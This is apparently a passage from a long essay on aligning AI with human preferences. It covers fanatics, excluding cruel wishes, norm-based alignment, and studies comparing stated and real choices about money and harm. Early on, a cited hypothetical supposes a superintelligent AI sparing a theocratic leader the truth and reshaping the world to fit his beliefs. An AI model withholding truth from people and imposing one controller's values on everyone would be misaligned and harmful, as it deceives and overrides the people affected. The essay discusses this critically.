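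Proposals for a *long reflection* leave the thinking to actual people. Humanity would first make itself reasonably safe, then take as long as it needed to work out what it values before doing anything irreversible. We would see whether Martin changed his mind instead of having to trust a prediction. Althaus and Harris think a literal long reflection is probably unrealistic, but say that newer proposals such as "viatopia" keep the emphasis on exploring and reflecting before big decisions.

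The case for including everyone is that more viewpoints make it more likely that someone will notice a mistake. People who still disagree at the end could also trade. For example, those who care most about happiness and those who care most about wisdom could build a society with plenty of both. Opponents of hell might offer Martin something he wants if he gives up his wish for it. But if he sees eternal punishment as a matter of justice, he may regard any offer as a bribe. And if such offers became common, others would have a reason to adopt cruel wishes so they could get something in return for dropping them.

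### People who don't want to be corrected

Althaus and Harris argue that idealisation may fail with fanatics, the people for whom it matters most. They define a fanatic as someone who is certain of their beliefs, divides humanity into good and evil, and would use any means necessary. A fanatic may reject the idea that learning more should change their beliefs. Becoming more like the person they wish they were might make them more devout and less willing to doubt.

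Althaus and Harris give the example of a theocratic state's leader who gets control of a superintelligent AI in 2040, after a career of torture and executions. To change his mind, the AI would have to show him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. They suggest that an AI trying to serve his interests might spare him this and reshape the world to match his beliefs.

The example is less decisive than it looks because it relies on inferring what the leader deeply wants from how he has lived, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the same behaviour fits many different goals. He may want above all to enforce his religion, or he may want to do what God wants and be wrong about what that is. In the second case, learning the truth would undermine his reason for the executions, however much he hated hearing it. We don't know how many fanatics are of each kind.

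They also cite surveys in which over 90% of people in Pakistan and over 50% in Iran agreed that religion is always right when it conflicts with science. These answers may be mostly expressive, so they don't show what people would do if they found strong evidence against a particular belief.

Yudkowsky has a more hopeful argument about fanatics. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled enough to build a superintelligent AI and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask themselves what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew with the same job. Telling him to follow the Quran would be pointless, but he might accept advice to distrust his present opinions and include all of humanity in the extrapolation. The programmers should then follow that advice themselves.

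Althaus and Harris reply that fanatics could steal or adapt the technology without having the caution it took to invent it. Fanatical regimes have built advanced rockets without becoming any wiser. This seems right, so who controls the AI may matter more than how well it idealises preferences. They suggest persuading some fanatics to accept a neutral process of learning by pointing out that, if their beliefs are right, more knowledge can only confirm them. But fanatics are good at fitting awkward evidence into what they already believe.

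### Leaving some preferences out

A simpler way to deal with Martin is to ignore his wish. Harsanyi argues that a society deciding what is best for everyone should exclude antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He would correct people's preferences first, but would still give no weight to the pleasure a fully informed and careful sadist takes in hurting people. He reasons that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, which doesn't require helping one person harm another.

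Martin will say that he feels no malice and only wants justice. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* similarly distinguishes spite, envy or malice from punishing someone for breaking a social norm, which it treats as more prosocial. If Harsanyi's rule excludes only spite, Martin's wish may count in full. If it excludes every wish for someone to suffer, it also excludes the common view that a murderer deserves some time in prison even if that prevents no further crime. To allow prison but forbid hell, we need a view about how much suffering people can deserve, and Martin disagrees with us about that.

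The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin classified preferences by whom they concern rather than by motive. A *personal* preference is about a person's own goods and opportunities, and an *external* preference is about other people's. Dworkin argued that counting external preferences lets some people's wants count twice. Suppose 45 people in a town want a theatre for their own use and 40 want a swimming pool for theirs. The other 15 would use neither, but favour the pool because they admire swimmers. The pool wins by 55 to 45 if all preferences count, but the theatre wins by 45 to 40 if only personal ones do.

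Martin's wish is external, so Dworkin's rule removes it whether he is cruel or fair-minded. But the rule removes a lot more besides:

| Wish | If we ignore antisocial preferences | If we ignore external preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Evil people should suffer forever | Depends on Martin's motive | Doesn't count |
| No one should suffer forever | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Humanity should survive after my death | Counts | Doesn't count |
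| I want protection from murderers | Counts | Counts |

The third wish is a serious problem for an AI that has to deal with catastrophic risks. If only personal preferences count, an extinction that happens after everyone now alive has died goes against nobody's preferences. Dworkin's aim was to stop a majority's prejudices from passing as a benefit to society, not to say which concerns matter in general. Dworkin wanted individual rights to do this because voting can't separate the two kinds of preference. We could ignore only hostile external preferences, but then we would again have to decide which ones are hostile.

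The political theorist Robert Goodin called the general practice "laundering preferences". A society can filter what goes into a decision by ignoring some preferences, or filter what comes out by counting all of them and then forbidding certain results. Goodin defended filtering the inputs partly by arguing that people have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker who wishes not to crave cigarettes has no complaint if we ignore the craving. Having to argue in public also leads people to leave out wants they can't defend. Neither consideration would exclude Martin's wish, because he approves of it and is happy to defend it in public as justice.

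Counting every preference equally is itself a moral standard, and one that few people would accept for sadistic preferences. The objection that all these rules need a moral standard from outside the preferences themselves is therefore weaker than it seems. Exclusion at least puts that standard in a short list that people can read and dispute. Forbidding eternal torture outright is probably safer than sorting out the motives of everyone who wants it.

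### Norms in place of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, goes further and rejects preferences as the target altogether. They accept that an AI can sometimes aim at what a person would want if better informed. But people's values also change for reasons other than learning, such as when they take up a new way of life or adapt to an oppressive one. The later preferences are then no better informed than the earlier ones, so the AI can't choose between them by asking what the person would want with full information.

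They propose that an AI should meet the standards of its role. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what the user wants, helps with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, and lets the user's values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it might try to dissuade an angry user from doing harm, and might refuse a direct request to hurt someone. If Martin asked such an assistant to design an eternal prison, it could refuse without predicting what he would think after a thousand years of reflection, though it could still help him write an essay defending hell.

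Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do something like this, because raters mostly judge which reply is more helpful or less harmful, and those judgements are evidence about a standard.

For AIs that affect many people, the standards should come from negotiation. Ideally, nobody could reasonably reject them, and the people Martin wants to punish have good reason to reject his. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree more easily on a limited set of norms than on a ranking of every possible outcome. Where people can't agree, an AI could follow the norms they would hypothetically agree to. But then someone has to predict what people would accept under fair conditions, which is close to the idealisation that the proposal was supposed to replace. Althaus and Harris add that fanatics who control the process could choose a holy book as the standard.

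Norms may also rest on stated attitudes. More than 170 countries have joined the United Nations Convention against Torture, which allows no exceptions, even in war. Yet some of them still torture people, so joining was partly a statement they did not act on. The convention's definition of torture also leaves out pain that arises only from lawful sanctions, a gap that a government of people like Martin might try to use. Still, prisoners and courts can appeal to a treaty, and we can see how it works over the years, neither of which is possible with a survey answer.

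Smart and colleagues recommend learning much more about what values mean to the people who hold them, which anthropologists call "thick" description. For Martin, this would mean finding out what he means by "evil", where he learned to talk about hell, and whether people in his community ever act on such talk. He might be repeating a line from a sermon, or he might have lost a daughter. Smart and colleagues classed only 3% of the alignment papers they read as thick, but this figure is very rough because their annotators agreed on the question only about half the time. An AI could use a thick description to understand what Martin's statement is evidence of. The description wouldn't be enough to decide whether to do what he wants, because some communities have values that are both deeply rooted and cruel.

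Some researchers use structured conversation to find such reasons. In a 2024 study, Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about what they would pay attention to in difficult cases, such as advising a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Participants then judged which considerations were wiser in which situations. About 89% thought the result was fair, even if other participants hadn't judged their value the wisest. In the same year, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues had a language model draft statements for small groups in Britain who disagreed about political questions. Participants preferred its drafts to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

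Martin might do well in such an interview. If asked what matters when dealing with a murderer, he may say that nobody should get away with it and that the victims' families should feel heard, neither of which requires eternal pain. But he could also be giving a more respectable answer than the one he believes. Nobody in these studies had to punish anyone or live under the resulting rules.

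## Does real money change what people choose?

Correcting people's preferences, excluding some of them and negotiating over norms all start from what people have said or done. It therefore matters how much people's answers would change if those answers had real consequences. Money is the easiest consequence to attach to a choice, and economists have compared hypothetical and real payments for more than 50 years.

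### How the experiments work

Suppose researchers want to know what people will pay for a coffee mug. They randomly divide volunteers into two groups and ask everyone for the highest price they would pay. In one group, the researchers then draw a price at random. Anyone who named at least that price must buy the mug at the drawn price, and everyone else gets no mug. The other group answers the same question about the same mug under the same rule, but only imagines the sale. The researchers then compare the average price each group named.

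The random draw gives the paying group a reason to state their true value. Someone who values the mug at $8 but says $12 would overpay by $2 if the draw were $10. If they said $5 and the draw were $6, they would miss the chance to buy the mug for $2 less than it's worth to them.

Studies that compare hypothetical choices with real ones need the same payment rule for both groups. Otherwise, the results reflect the difference in rules as well as the effect of real money. If researchers ask one group what a cleaner river is worth and ask the other for donations to clean it, some of the second group will keep their money and hope that others give. Carson and Groves (2010), in *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions*, point out that real donations then understate what the river is worth to people. Survey error therefore doesn't explain the whole gap between the two groups.

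The real payments are also somewhat artificial, since people often know that researchers are watching them. Wuyang Hu, an economist who has reviewed these studies, told Crane that he takes them "with a grain of salt" (*In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*, 2018).

### Why the reviews disagree

Reviewers have pooled these experiments many times, and their average ratios of stated to real value range from about 1.2 to 3.2. In 2001 the economists John List and Craig Gallet reviewed 29 studies and found that people overstated their values by a factor of about three. Murphy, Allen and colleagues used stricter criteria in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, excluding studies of what people would accept to give something up and requiring the same payment rule in the hypothetical and real-money groups. Across the remaining 28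 studies, which had 83 comparisons, the mean ratio was 2.60 but the median was 1.35.

Eight made-up ratios show how both figures can be right: 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0 and 11.4.

| Way of summarising the eight ratios | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 2.60 |
| Median | 1.35 |
| Mean of the logarithms, turned back into a ratio | 1.71 |
| The same, without the 11.4 | 1.30 |

A single extreme study doubles the mean but hardly moves the median. Similarly, in the real data, the ten highest ratios averaged 10.3 and the other 73 averaged 1.54. Murphy and colleagues could not find what the extreme cases had in common. This makes it hard to apply a standard correction to a new question, because researchers can't tell beforehand whether that question will be an extreme case.

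The choice of summary also explains much of the disagreement among later reviews. Kanya, Saghera and colleagues (2019), in *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, collected 159 comparisons and found a mean ratio of 3.2. Pooling the results with a statistical model lowered the estimate to 1.79 for studies that reported average amounts and 2.37 for studies that reported percentages. They also warn that the hypothetical and real surveys often differed in design, so some of the gap may not be due to the use of real money.

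Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2019), in *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, found a mean hypothetical bias of 2.11 and a median of 1.41 across 462 comparisons. But over a third of the comparisons came from surveys that had tried to correct the bias. The mean was 2.52 without corrections and 1.42 with them.

The lowest estimate comes from *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020), which found that people overstated what they would pay by only 21%. This is partly because it covered only private goods and services, which people are used to buying. It also averaged logarithms and dropped two extreme studies, with ratios of about eight and nine, much like the last row of the made-up example.

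| Review | Comparisons | Summary ratio |
|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 58 | Mean about 3 |
| Murphy and colleagues | 83 | Mean 2.60, median 1.35 |
| Kanya and colleagues | 159 | Mean 3.2, pooled 1.79 or 2.37 |
| Atozou and colleagues | 462 | Mean 2.11, median 1.41 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 115 | 1.21, from averaged logarithms |

For an ordinary survey without corrections, 1.5 is therefore a better guess than 3. The median in Atozou and colleagues' uncorrected studies was 1.58.

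### What makes the gap larger

Reviews disagree about whether people overstate more for public goods, such as clean air, than for things they buy for themselves. The question matters here because preventing a catastrophe is a public good. List and Gallet found that people overstate less for private goods, a 2017 review by Foster and Burrows found that they overstate more, and Murphy and colleagues' answer depended on which other variables they included. In Atozou and colleagues' data, the medians were almost the same, at 1.41 for private goods and 1.39 for public ones.

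The evidence on question format is only a little clearer. Murphy and colleagues found a smaller gap when people chose between options or voted yes or no than when they named an amount. But for consumer goods, Schmidt and Bijmolt found that inferring a person's price from choices between products added about 10 percentage points to the overstatement. They had expected it might do better because choosing between products is more like shopping. The type of product mattered more. Their model predicts that people who name a price directly overstate it by 9% for everyday goods and 28% for specialty goods, which people buy rarely and after a lot of searching.

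Murphy and colleagues mainly found that the gap between stated and real sums grows with the stated sum. Their model predicts almost no overstatement when people say $10, but stated sums twice the real ones when they say $32.50. If the trend continued, answers about huge sums would be nearly useless. But some of the trend is probably an artifact, because the stated sum is also the numerator in the ratio of stated to real sums. A study whose participants happened to exaggerate will have both a large stated sum and a large ratio.

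People don't always overstate what they would pay. Ehmke, Lusk and List, in *Is Hypothetical Bias a Universal Phenomenon?*, ran the same kind of vote in China, France, Niger and two American states. The bias differed between places, and participants in Niger said they would pay less than they really would. An AI that tried to correct for overstatement by dividing everyone's answers by the same number would make the answers from Niger less accurate.

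### Warnings and doubts

Researchers have three main ways to reduce the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. They can warn respondents that people tend to exaggerate in surveys, ask how certain they are of their answers, or stress that the survey has consequences. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018), a review of 131 studies, found that all three help. According to Crane, warnings cut the gap by 41%, certainty questions by 99%, and stressing consequences by 95%. If people say they would pay $20 but actually pay $10, a typical warning would lower the stated amount to about $16, and a certainty question would lower it to almost exactly $10.

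Carson and Groves distrust warnings against exaggeration. A respondent who hears that other people said yes and then didn't pay may conclude that the product was disappointing or that they can avoid paying too. Either thought could change the answer without making it more honest. Researchers also tend to count any fall in the stated amount as a success, though in Niger such a warning would presumably have increased the error.

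A Thai study shows what the 99% figure for certainty questions depends on. In *External Validity of Contingent Valuation*, Ryan, Mentzakis and colleagues asked parents of young children whether they would buy a six-month dental plan at a price between 200 and 400 baht. About a week and a half later, they offered the same parents the plan at the same price, this time for real money.

Of the 135 parents who answered both the survey and the real offer, 45% said in the survey that they would buy the plan, and 18.5% bought it. A separate group who received only the real offer bought it at almost the same rate, so answering the survey first doesn't seem to have affected the decision.

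Because the study followed the same people, it also shows how well each parent's answer predicted what that parent did. A no was much more reliable than a yes. Only one of the 74 parents who said no bought the plan, and only 24 of the 61 who said yes did. Of the 21 who were "absolutely" sure they would pay, 17 did. Counting only those 21 as buyers gives a purchase rate close to the real one, but it misses eight of the 25 parents who bought the plan.

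The parents also rated their certainty from 0 to 10:

| Who counts as a yes | Share of parents |
|---|---|
| Everyone who said yes | 45.2% |
| Certainty of 8 or more | 28.2% |
| Certainty of 9 or more | 17.0% |
| Certainty of 10 | 11.1% |
| *Parents who bought the plan* | *18.5%* |

The right cut-off here is 9, but the researchers know this only because they also sold the plan. Nobody has data on real choices about human extinction, so the cut-off for such a question can't be set this way. Certainty may also mean something different for questions about extinction. For example, someone can be absolutely sure that they would sacrifice themselves for humanity because they have never had to think about it.

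### Surveys that might count

Carson and Groves think most researchers in this field ask the wrong question. They would instead ask whether a survey is *consequential*, meaning that respondents care about the result and think their answers might influence it. Economic theory doesn't predict how people will answer a survey that has no influence, because every answer leaves them equally well off. The usual experiments compare such surveys with real payments, so Carson and Groves call these experiments useless for judging surveys that a government will read.

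Their argument for honest answers is short. Suppose a city asks residents whether it should build a park and charge each of them $75. A yes raises the chance of the park by some small amount *d*. For someone who values the park at *v* dollars, the expected gain from saying yes is

*d* × (*v* − 75)

This is positive if the park is worth more than $75 to them and negative if it is worth less, however small *d* is, so they should answer truthfully. The argument holds only if people are asked a single yes-or-no question, the city can make them pay, and each additional yes makes the park more likely to be built. It fails when a charity asks whether people would donate, because saying yes might get the project started and they can decide later whether to give. For the same reason, shoppers should exaggerate their interest in a new product, and surveys do tend to predict too many sales.

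The weakness is that *d* can be tiny. If the park is worth $60 to someone and *d* is 1 in 1,000, a false yes costs them an expected 1.5 cents, so Brennan and Lomasky's argument about expressive voting applies here too. Carson and Groves's result requires respondents to care only about the outcome.

Real votes give the theory some support. Carson and Groves cite a survey on a water supply in Rhode Island. *Is hypothetical bias universal?* (Johnston, 2006) compared the survey with a later binding referendum. At a price of $250, 48% of respondents were in favour, and 46% of voters approved it. The match is close, but it shows only that the averages agree.

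Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, tested the idea more directly in Quebec. Their 220 participants voted on 12 projects to plant trees beside roads and streams, each at a personal cost of C$10 to C$75. In the simplest version with real payment, the researchers rolled a die to pick one project, then rolled two more to get a number from 0 to 99. If at least that percentage of votes were yes, everyone paid and the trees were planted. A fourth group of 55 people paid nothing, but knew that policymakers would see the results.

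The real votes implied an average value of C$45 for 600 metres of roadside with three rows of trees, while the survey implied C$60, about a third more. The researchers then removed the 25 survey participants who thought the authorities would take little or no account of their choices. The difference between the remaining 30 and the people who paid was no longer statistically significant.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because a study of 30 people could easily miss a moderate gap. The researchers also didn't assign people's beliefs at random, and people who trust the government to listen may be more careful in general. Vossler and colleagues warn that the result may not hold on hotly debated topics, where people have entrenched political views. Extreme punishment and political power are such topics.

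### Birds and oil

Even if people answer sincerely, they may not consider the problem's size. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to keep migratory birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

Economists call this scope insensitivity: people value a large harm or benefit little more than a small one of the same kind. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues suggested that people picture a single oil-soaked bird and pay according to how the image makes them feel, so the number of birds hardly matters. None of the corrections for exaggeration solves this. For example, halving all the answers gives $40, $39 and $44, which are just as insensitive to the number of birds.

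But the bird study had a flaw. Participants also read that the deaths were much less than 1%, less than 1% or about 2% of the bird population. Someone who cares about the survival of the species could reasonably consider all three losses minor.

The bird study, which Exxon funded, was part of a financial dispute over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The tanker spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. The state commissioned a survey from Richard Carson and colleagues, who asked about 1,000 American households whether they would pay a one-time tax to prevent another such spill. The median household was willing to pay about $31, or $2.8 billion across roughly 90 million households. Exxon settled with the state and federal governments for about $1 billion in 1991.

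Contingent valuation puts a price on something by asking people what they would pay for it. Carson (2012) defends the method in *Contingent Valuation*, arguing that someone may be willing to pay for a wilderness they will never visit, and that markets don't generally reveal this. A court that ignored such answers would in effect value the Alaskan coast at zero for everyone who doesn't fish or holiday there.

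The economist Jerry Hausman thinks the answers are worse than having no answers. In *Contingent Valuation*, Hausman (2012) calls the method hopeless and says scope is probably its most intractable problem. He believes many respondents have no stable preference to report and are "essentially inventing their answers on the fly". He would give the method no weight in public decisions until it overcomes its long-standing problems, and would rely instead on elected politicians, or on experts who work out what it costs to restore the damaged area.

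Defenders of surveys reply that the bird study is unusual, and that people in most well-designed tests do pay more for more. This is a good answer to the claim that all the responses are invented, but passing such a test only requires a statistically significant increase. If people would pay $30 to save one lake and $36 to save ten, they may pass, but we still don't know how much they would pay to save a thousand. Anyone using surveys to compare a disaster that kills a million people with one that kills everyone needs to know how fast the value people place on preventing a harm rises with its size.

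Hausman's alternative has its own difficulty here, since experts can price the restoration of a beach but not of humanity.

### Very large sums

Most of the experiments so far involved less than $100, so people may have had little reason to take even the real payments seriously. A few researchers have used much larger stakes.

In 2002 the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury gave people ten choices between a safe and a risky lottery. The safe one paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky one paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize was 10% in the first choice and rose to 100% in the last. Someone who wanted only the highest average payment would choose the safe lottery four times and then switch to the risky one.

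With these small sums, people chose the safe lottery about 5.2 times on average. Holt and Laury then multiplied all the prizes. When the prizes were real, the average rose to 6.0 at 20 times the original sums and 7.2 at 90 times. When the larger prizes were imaginary, the average stayed at around 5, so people who imagined risking hundreds of dollars were about as willing to take risks as people who risked a few real dollars.

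At 90 times the original sums, the risky lottery paid $346.50 or $9. Someone who still chooses the safer option in the seventh choice gives up $76 on average to avoid a 30% chance of getting only $9. Fewer than 40 people faced the two highest stakes. Everyone had also made the low-stakes choices first, which may have affected their later ones, but Holt and Laury found the same pattern in a later experiment without this problem.

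Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011) raised the stakes in the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. People often reject small offers, giving up money to punish someone they think is unfair. The researchers ran the game in villages in north-east India with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or 1.6 to 1,600 hours' wages. They encouraged low offers so that there would be enough to study.

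As the stakes rose, people rejected offers of the same percentage less often, and at the highest stakes they rejected almost none. Turning down a 10% offer at those stakes meant giving up 160 hours' wages. The villagers may have been as angry as they would have been over 20 rupees, but unwilling to lose that much money by acting on it.

High stakes can thus make people more cautious and less willing to pay for punishment, but they don't seem to make people much better at reasoning. Benjamin Enke and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong. Some tested whether people ignore how common something is when they judge how likely it is, or whether an irrelevant number sways their estimates. Some students earned nothing for a right answer, some earned a normal laboratory payment, and some could earn more than a month's income. The highest payment made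 students spend 40% longer on the problems, but they did only slightly better or no better. If scope insensitivity is a similar mistake, people might still make it when a decision is real and important.

These sums are very large for an experiment but small compared with lifetime earnings. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours, so the biggest prize in India was worth about 2% of a working lifetime's pay. Participants also risked only money they had just been offered, not their savings or their lives. A bad decision hurt at most one other player, who missed out on some money.

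## Does real harm to others change what people choose?

Experiments can't involve real deaths, so researchers have used electric shocks, cancelled meals and small payments to test whether people mean what they say about killing. These experiments are often versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one.

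### Mice, meals and money

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) brought students one at a time into a room with two cages wired to a shock machine. One cage held five mice and the other held one. An experimenter explained that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. Of the 192 students, 84% pressed the button. Of another 83 students who only read about the situation, 66% said they would press it. Making the choice seem real therefore made students more likely to hurt one mouse to spare five.

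No mouse actually received a shock, and many students had doubted that one would. After the timer had run out without a shock, they said they had been 55% sure on average that nothing would happen, though only 12 had been completely sure. Hindsight may have raised these ratings. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, ask whether such an experiment deceives the participants or the experimenters. Bostyn and colleagues answer that the results stayed the same when they left out the most sceptical students, and that most students felt very uncomfortable.

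An earlier experiment involved no deception and found a shift in the opposite direction. Gold, Colman and Pulford (2014), in *Cultural differences in responses to real-life and hypothetical trolley problems*, set aside 30p, enough for one meal, for each of several children in a Ugandan orphanage. Participants read about the children and then watched a ball roll across a screen towards photos of five of them, who would lose their meals if it hit. Clicking a switch sent the ball towards a photo of a sixth child instead. The researchers then took away the meals that participants had chosen to sacrifice.

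In the real experiment, 80% of the 45 British participants and 49% of the 61 Chinese participants clicked the switch. Colman and colleagues report that 91% of the British and 73% of the Chinese who only imagined the experiment said they would click. The British difference could easily be chance in groups this small. The Chinese difference is less likely to be chance, but language or time pressure might explain it. The imagined version was in Chinese with no time limit, while the real one was in English and gave people 11 seconds to act.

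In both experiments the chooser had nothing to gain. FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 people £20 each and told them that another participant was about to receive 20 electric shocks. Paying £1 cancelled a shock, and paying less weakened it. At the end, a random draw would multiply their remaining money by up to ten, so cancelling a shock cost an expected £5.50 if every multiple from one to ten was equally likely. After each decision, they watched what they thought was live video of the other person's hand. It was a recording of the researchers' accomplice receiving real shocks.

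These people kept £12.52 on average, and every one of them kept something. Among 26 others who read a short description and imagined the choice, the average was £1.53. When the researchers asked 88 people to compare the two versions, 74% wrongly thought participants would keep less money if the shocks were real.

The gap is probably exaggerated, because the written question only let people spend the £20 to prevent all the shocks or keep all of it. Someone who wanted to keep £5 couldn't say so, whereas people in the real version could choose a different amount for each shock. The published average and spread exactly match what we would see if 24 people gave up everything and two gave up nothing.

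A follow-up experiment removed this problem. FeldmanHall and colleagues had 15 people go through the whole procedure, including meeting the other participant and feeling a mild sample shock, but told them to imagine the money and the later shocks. They chose to keep about as much as the people who had real money. Groups of 15 and 20 are too small to reliably detect a difference of about £3, but large enough to detect one close to the original £11.

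### Milgram's forecasts

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s provide the best-known comparison of what people expect to do with what others did. A researcher told volunteers to shock another man each time he made a mistake in a memory test, raising the voltage in steps from 15 to 450. The other man was an accomplice and received no shocks. Milgram described the procedure to 110 psychiatrists, students and other adults and asked when they themselves would stop. Their average answer was around 135 volts, and nobody expected to go past 300. In a version where the volunteers could hear him protest, 25 of 40 men continued to 450.

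Milgram didn't put his forecasters through the experiment, so we don't know whether the people who expected to stop early would have done so. Their predictions were much closer to the results of another version, in which volunteers chose the voltage themselves. Of those 40 people, 38 never went above 150 volts and only one went to 450. The forecasters may have known quite well how much pain they wanted to cause but underestimated how hard it would be to refuse the experimenter.

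A better description of Milgram's experiment may not have made people's predictions much more accurate. In the 1970s the psychologist Günter Bierbrauer had people watch a re-enactment of one of Milgram's obedient participants, and they still greatly underestimated how many others would obey. In the experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues, by contrast, a realistic enough imagined version brought people's answers into line with real behaviour. But Bierbrauer's observers were predicting what other people would do, and nobody was telling them to continue.

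Later researchers have questioned Milgram's figures without overturning the main result. In 2009 Jerry Burger repeated the experiment but stopped it at 150 volts for ethical reasons. 70% of his participants were ready to go on, compared with 82.5% who continued past that point in Milgram's version. The psychologist Gina Perry found recordings in Milgram's archive in which the experimenter departed from the script and pressed people harder than the published account suggests. In 2020 Perry and colleagues also analysed Milgram's unpublished records and found that people who believed the shocks were painful were more likely to disobey. If disbelief made people more willing to continue, Milgram's obedience rate overstates how many would knowingly give a stranger painful shocks when told to. But disbelief probably can't explain all of the obedience, since about 80% of respondents to Milgram's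 follow-up questionnaire said they had fully or probably believed in the shocks.

### Who will press the button?

Bostyn and colleagues also tested whether students' earlier answers to imagined dilemmas predicted who would press the button. One to two weeks before the laboratory session, the students had rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice someone in each of ten dilemmas.

Students in the comparison group, who only imagined the mice, rated the same ten dilemmas. Each step up in their approval of sacrifice multiplied the odds that they would say they'd press the button by 2.14. For the real button, the odds of pressing were multiplied by 1.35, which is not significantly different from 1, the value that would mean no link. Starting from the group averages, one step would raise the share pressing from 66% to 81% in the imagined version, but only from 84% to 88% in the real one. Students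 who approved more of sacrifice did, however, have fewer doubts about their real decision and feel less uncomfortable making it.

Evans and Brandt (2019) object that finding a significant link in one group but not in the other doesn't show that the two links differ significantly. They tested the difference directly and didn't find a significant one. Their analysis gave moderate evidence that the ratings predicted both choices equally well, though the study had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference.

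In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) concede that the study was too small for this test. But they say the real-life group alone had a 97% chance of revealing a link as strong as the one in the imagined version. This seems optimistic, because their published figures imply a 95% range of about 0.7 to 2.7 for the real button, which includes 2.14. The experiment is therefore weak evidence either way about whether answers predict acts.

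Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, make a different criticism. The students had also rated how appropriate it would be *not* to sacrifice anyone. Subtracting this rating from their rating of the sacrifice gives a score that comes close to predicting the real choice. Bostyn and Roets reply that the score loses information, because someone who strongly approves of both options gets the same score as someone who approves of neither. Plunkett and Greene also argue that the dilemmas were meant to show why people respond differently to different situations, not to rank people. That is a good defence of the dilemmas as psychology, but an AI trying to learn one person's values from them would need the ranking.

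Bostyn and a larger group have since run the experiment with human victims and real shocks. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), participants chose between letting two people receive a painful shock and having a third person receive it instead. The victims were working with the researchers. An earlier version, *Beyond Hypotheticals*, covered 438 participants, and a second study brought the total to 794.

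In this study, people's answers to traditional dilemmas two weeks earlier predicted what they chose. The paper describes the link as moderate, while Bostyn calls it "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. The earlier dilemmas involved other situations, such as trolleys and the bombing of a terrorist hideout, so the study can show whether individuals' answers predict their choices but not how much real harm changes what people choose on average.

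After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again, and 35% of the 438 switched. According to Bostyn, the first choice did not predict the second. Nearly two thirds could still have repeated their choice if one option was popular. For example, if 77% picked that option each time, regardless of what they chose before, about 65% would make the same choice twice.

People switched mainly to spread the pain more evenly. Many had probably wanted a fair distribution all along but could only show it once somebody had already been hurt. Someone who saw only the button presses might conclude that they had changed their minds about whether to sacrifice one person for two. Their choices look inconsistent if you don't know the reason for them, as do those of Sen's dinner guest, who takes an apple only if it isn't the last one.

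*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) tested whether hypothetical answers predict real choices over a much longer period. The 301 participants had answered six hypothetical trolley questions four to five years earlier. In the new study, they saw 15 pictures of a trolley heading for bags of money, each representing another participant's $1 bonus, and chose whether to divert it. People whose old answers had always minimised deaths were about 13 percentage points more likely to minimise lost bonuses in every scenario. After such a long gap, participants are unlikely to have remembered their old answers well enough to copy them.

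But this includes easy scenarios, where the other track was empty and nobody had to lose a bonus. When every option destroyed someone's bonus, the advantage fell to 7 points and was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard. Dickinson also recruited mostly people with unusually "dark" or "light" personalities, so the link may be stronger or weaker in the general population.

The expected stakes were also small. In a scenario with five bonuses on one track and one on the other, a participant's choice counted only if the computer drew that scenario out of 15 and then picked that participant as the decision-maker from a group of seven. The choice therefore had at most a 1 in 105 chance of counting, and the wrong choice cost other people about 4 cents in expectation. However, choosing well cost the participant nothing, because the decision-maker's own dollar was safe.

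### What could explain the different directions

Real consequences made people more willing to hurt one mouse for five, less willing to take one child's meal for five, and much more willing to keep money while someone else was in pain. But most of these experiments changed more than the stakes:

| Choice | Imagined | Real or apparently real | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock one mouse to spare five | 66% | 84% | Students read about the cages instead of seeing them |
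| Take one child's meal to save five (British) | 91% | 80% | Only the real choice had a time limit |
| Take one child's meal to save five (Chinese) | 73% | 49% | Time limit, and the real version was in English |
| Keep money while someone receives shocks | £1.53 | £12.52 | The imagined choice was all or nothing |
| Obey orders up to 450 volts | 0 of 110 | 25 of 40 | Only the real version had someone giving orders |

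The type of harm may explain why the results differ. Bostyn and Roets point out that the orphans gained meals overall, whatever the participants did, so clicking the switch took away a bonus, whereas the mice faced pain they would not otherwise have felt. Colman and colleagues likewise warn against generalising from pain to other harms. This explanation may well be right, but nobody has tested it by running the same real dilemma with both kinds of harm.

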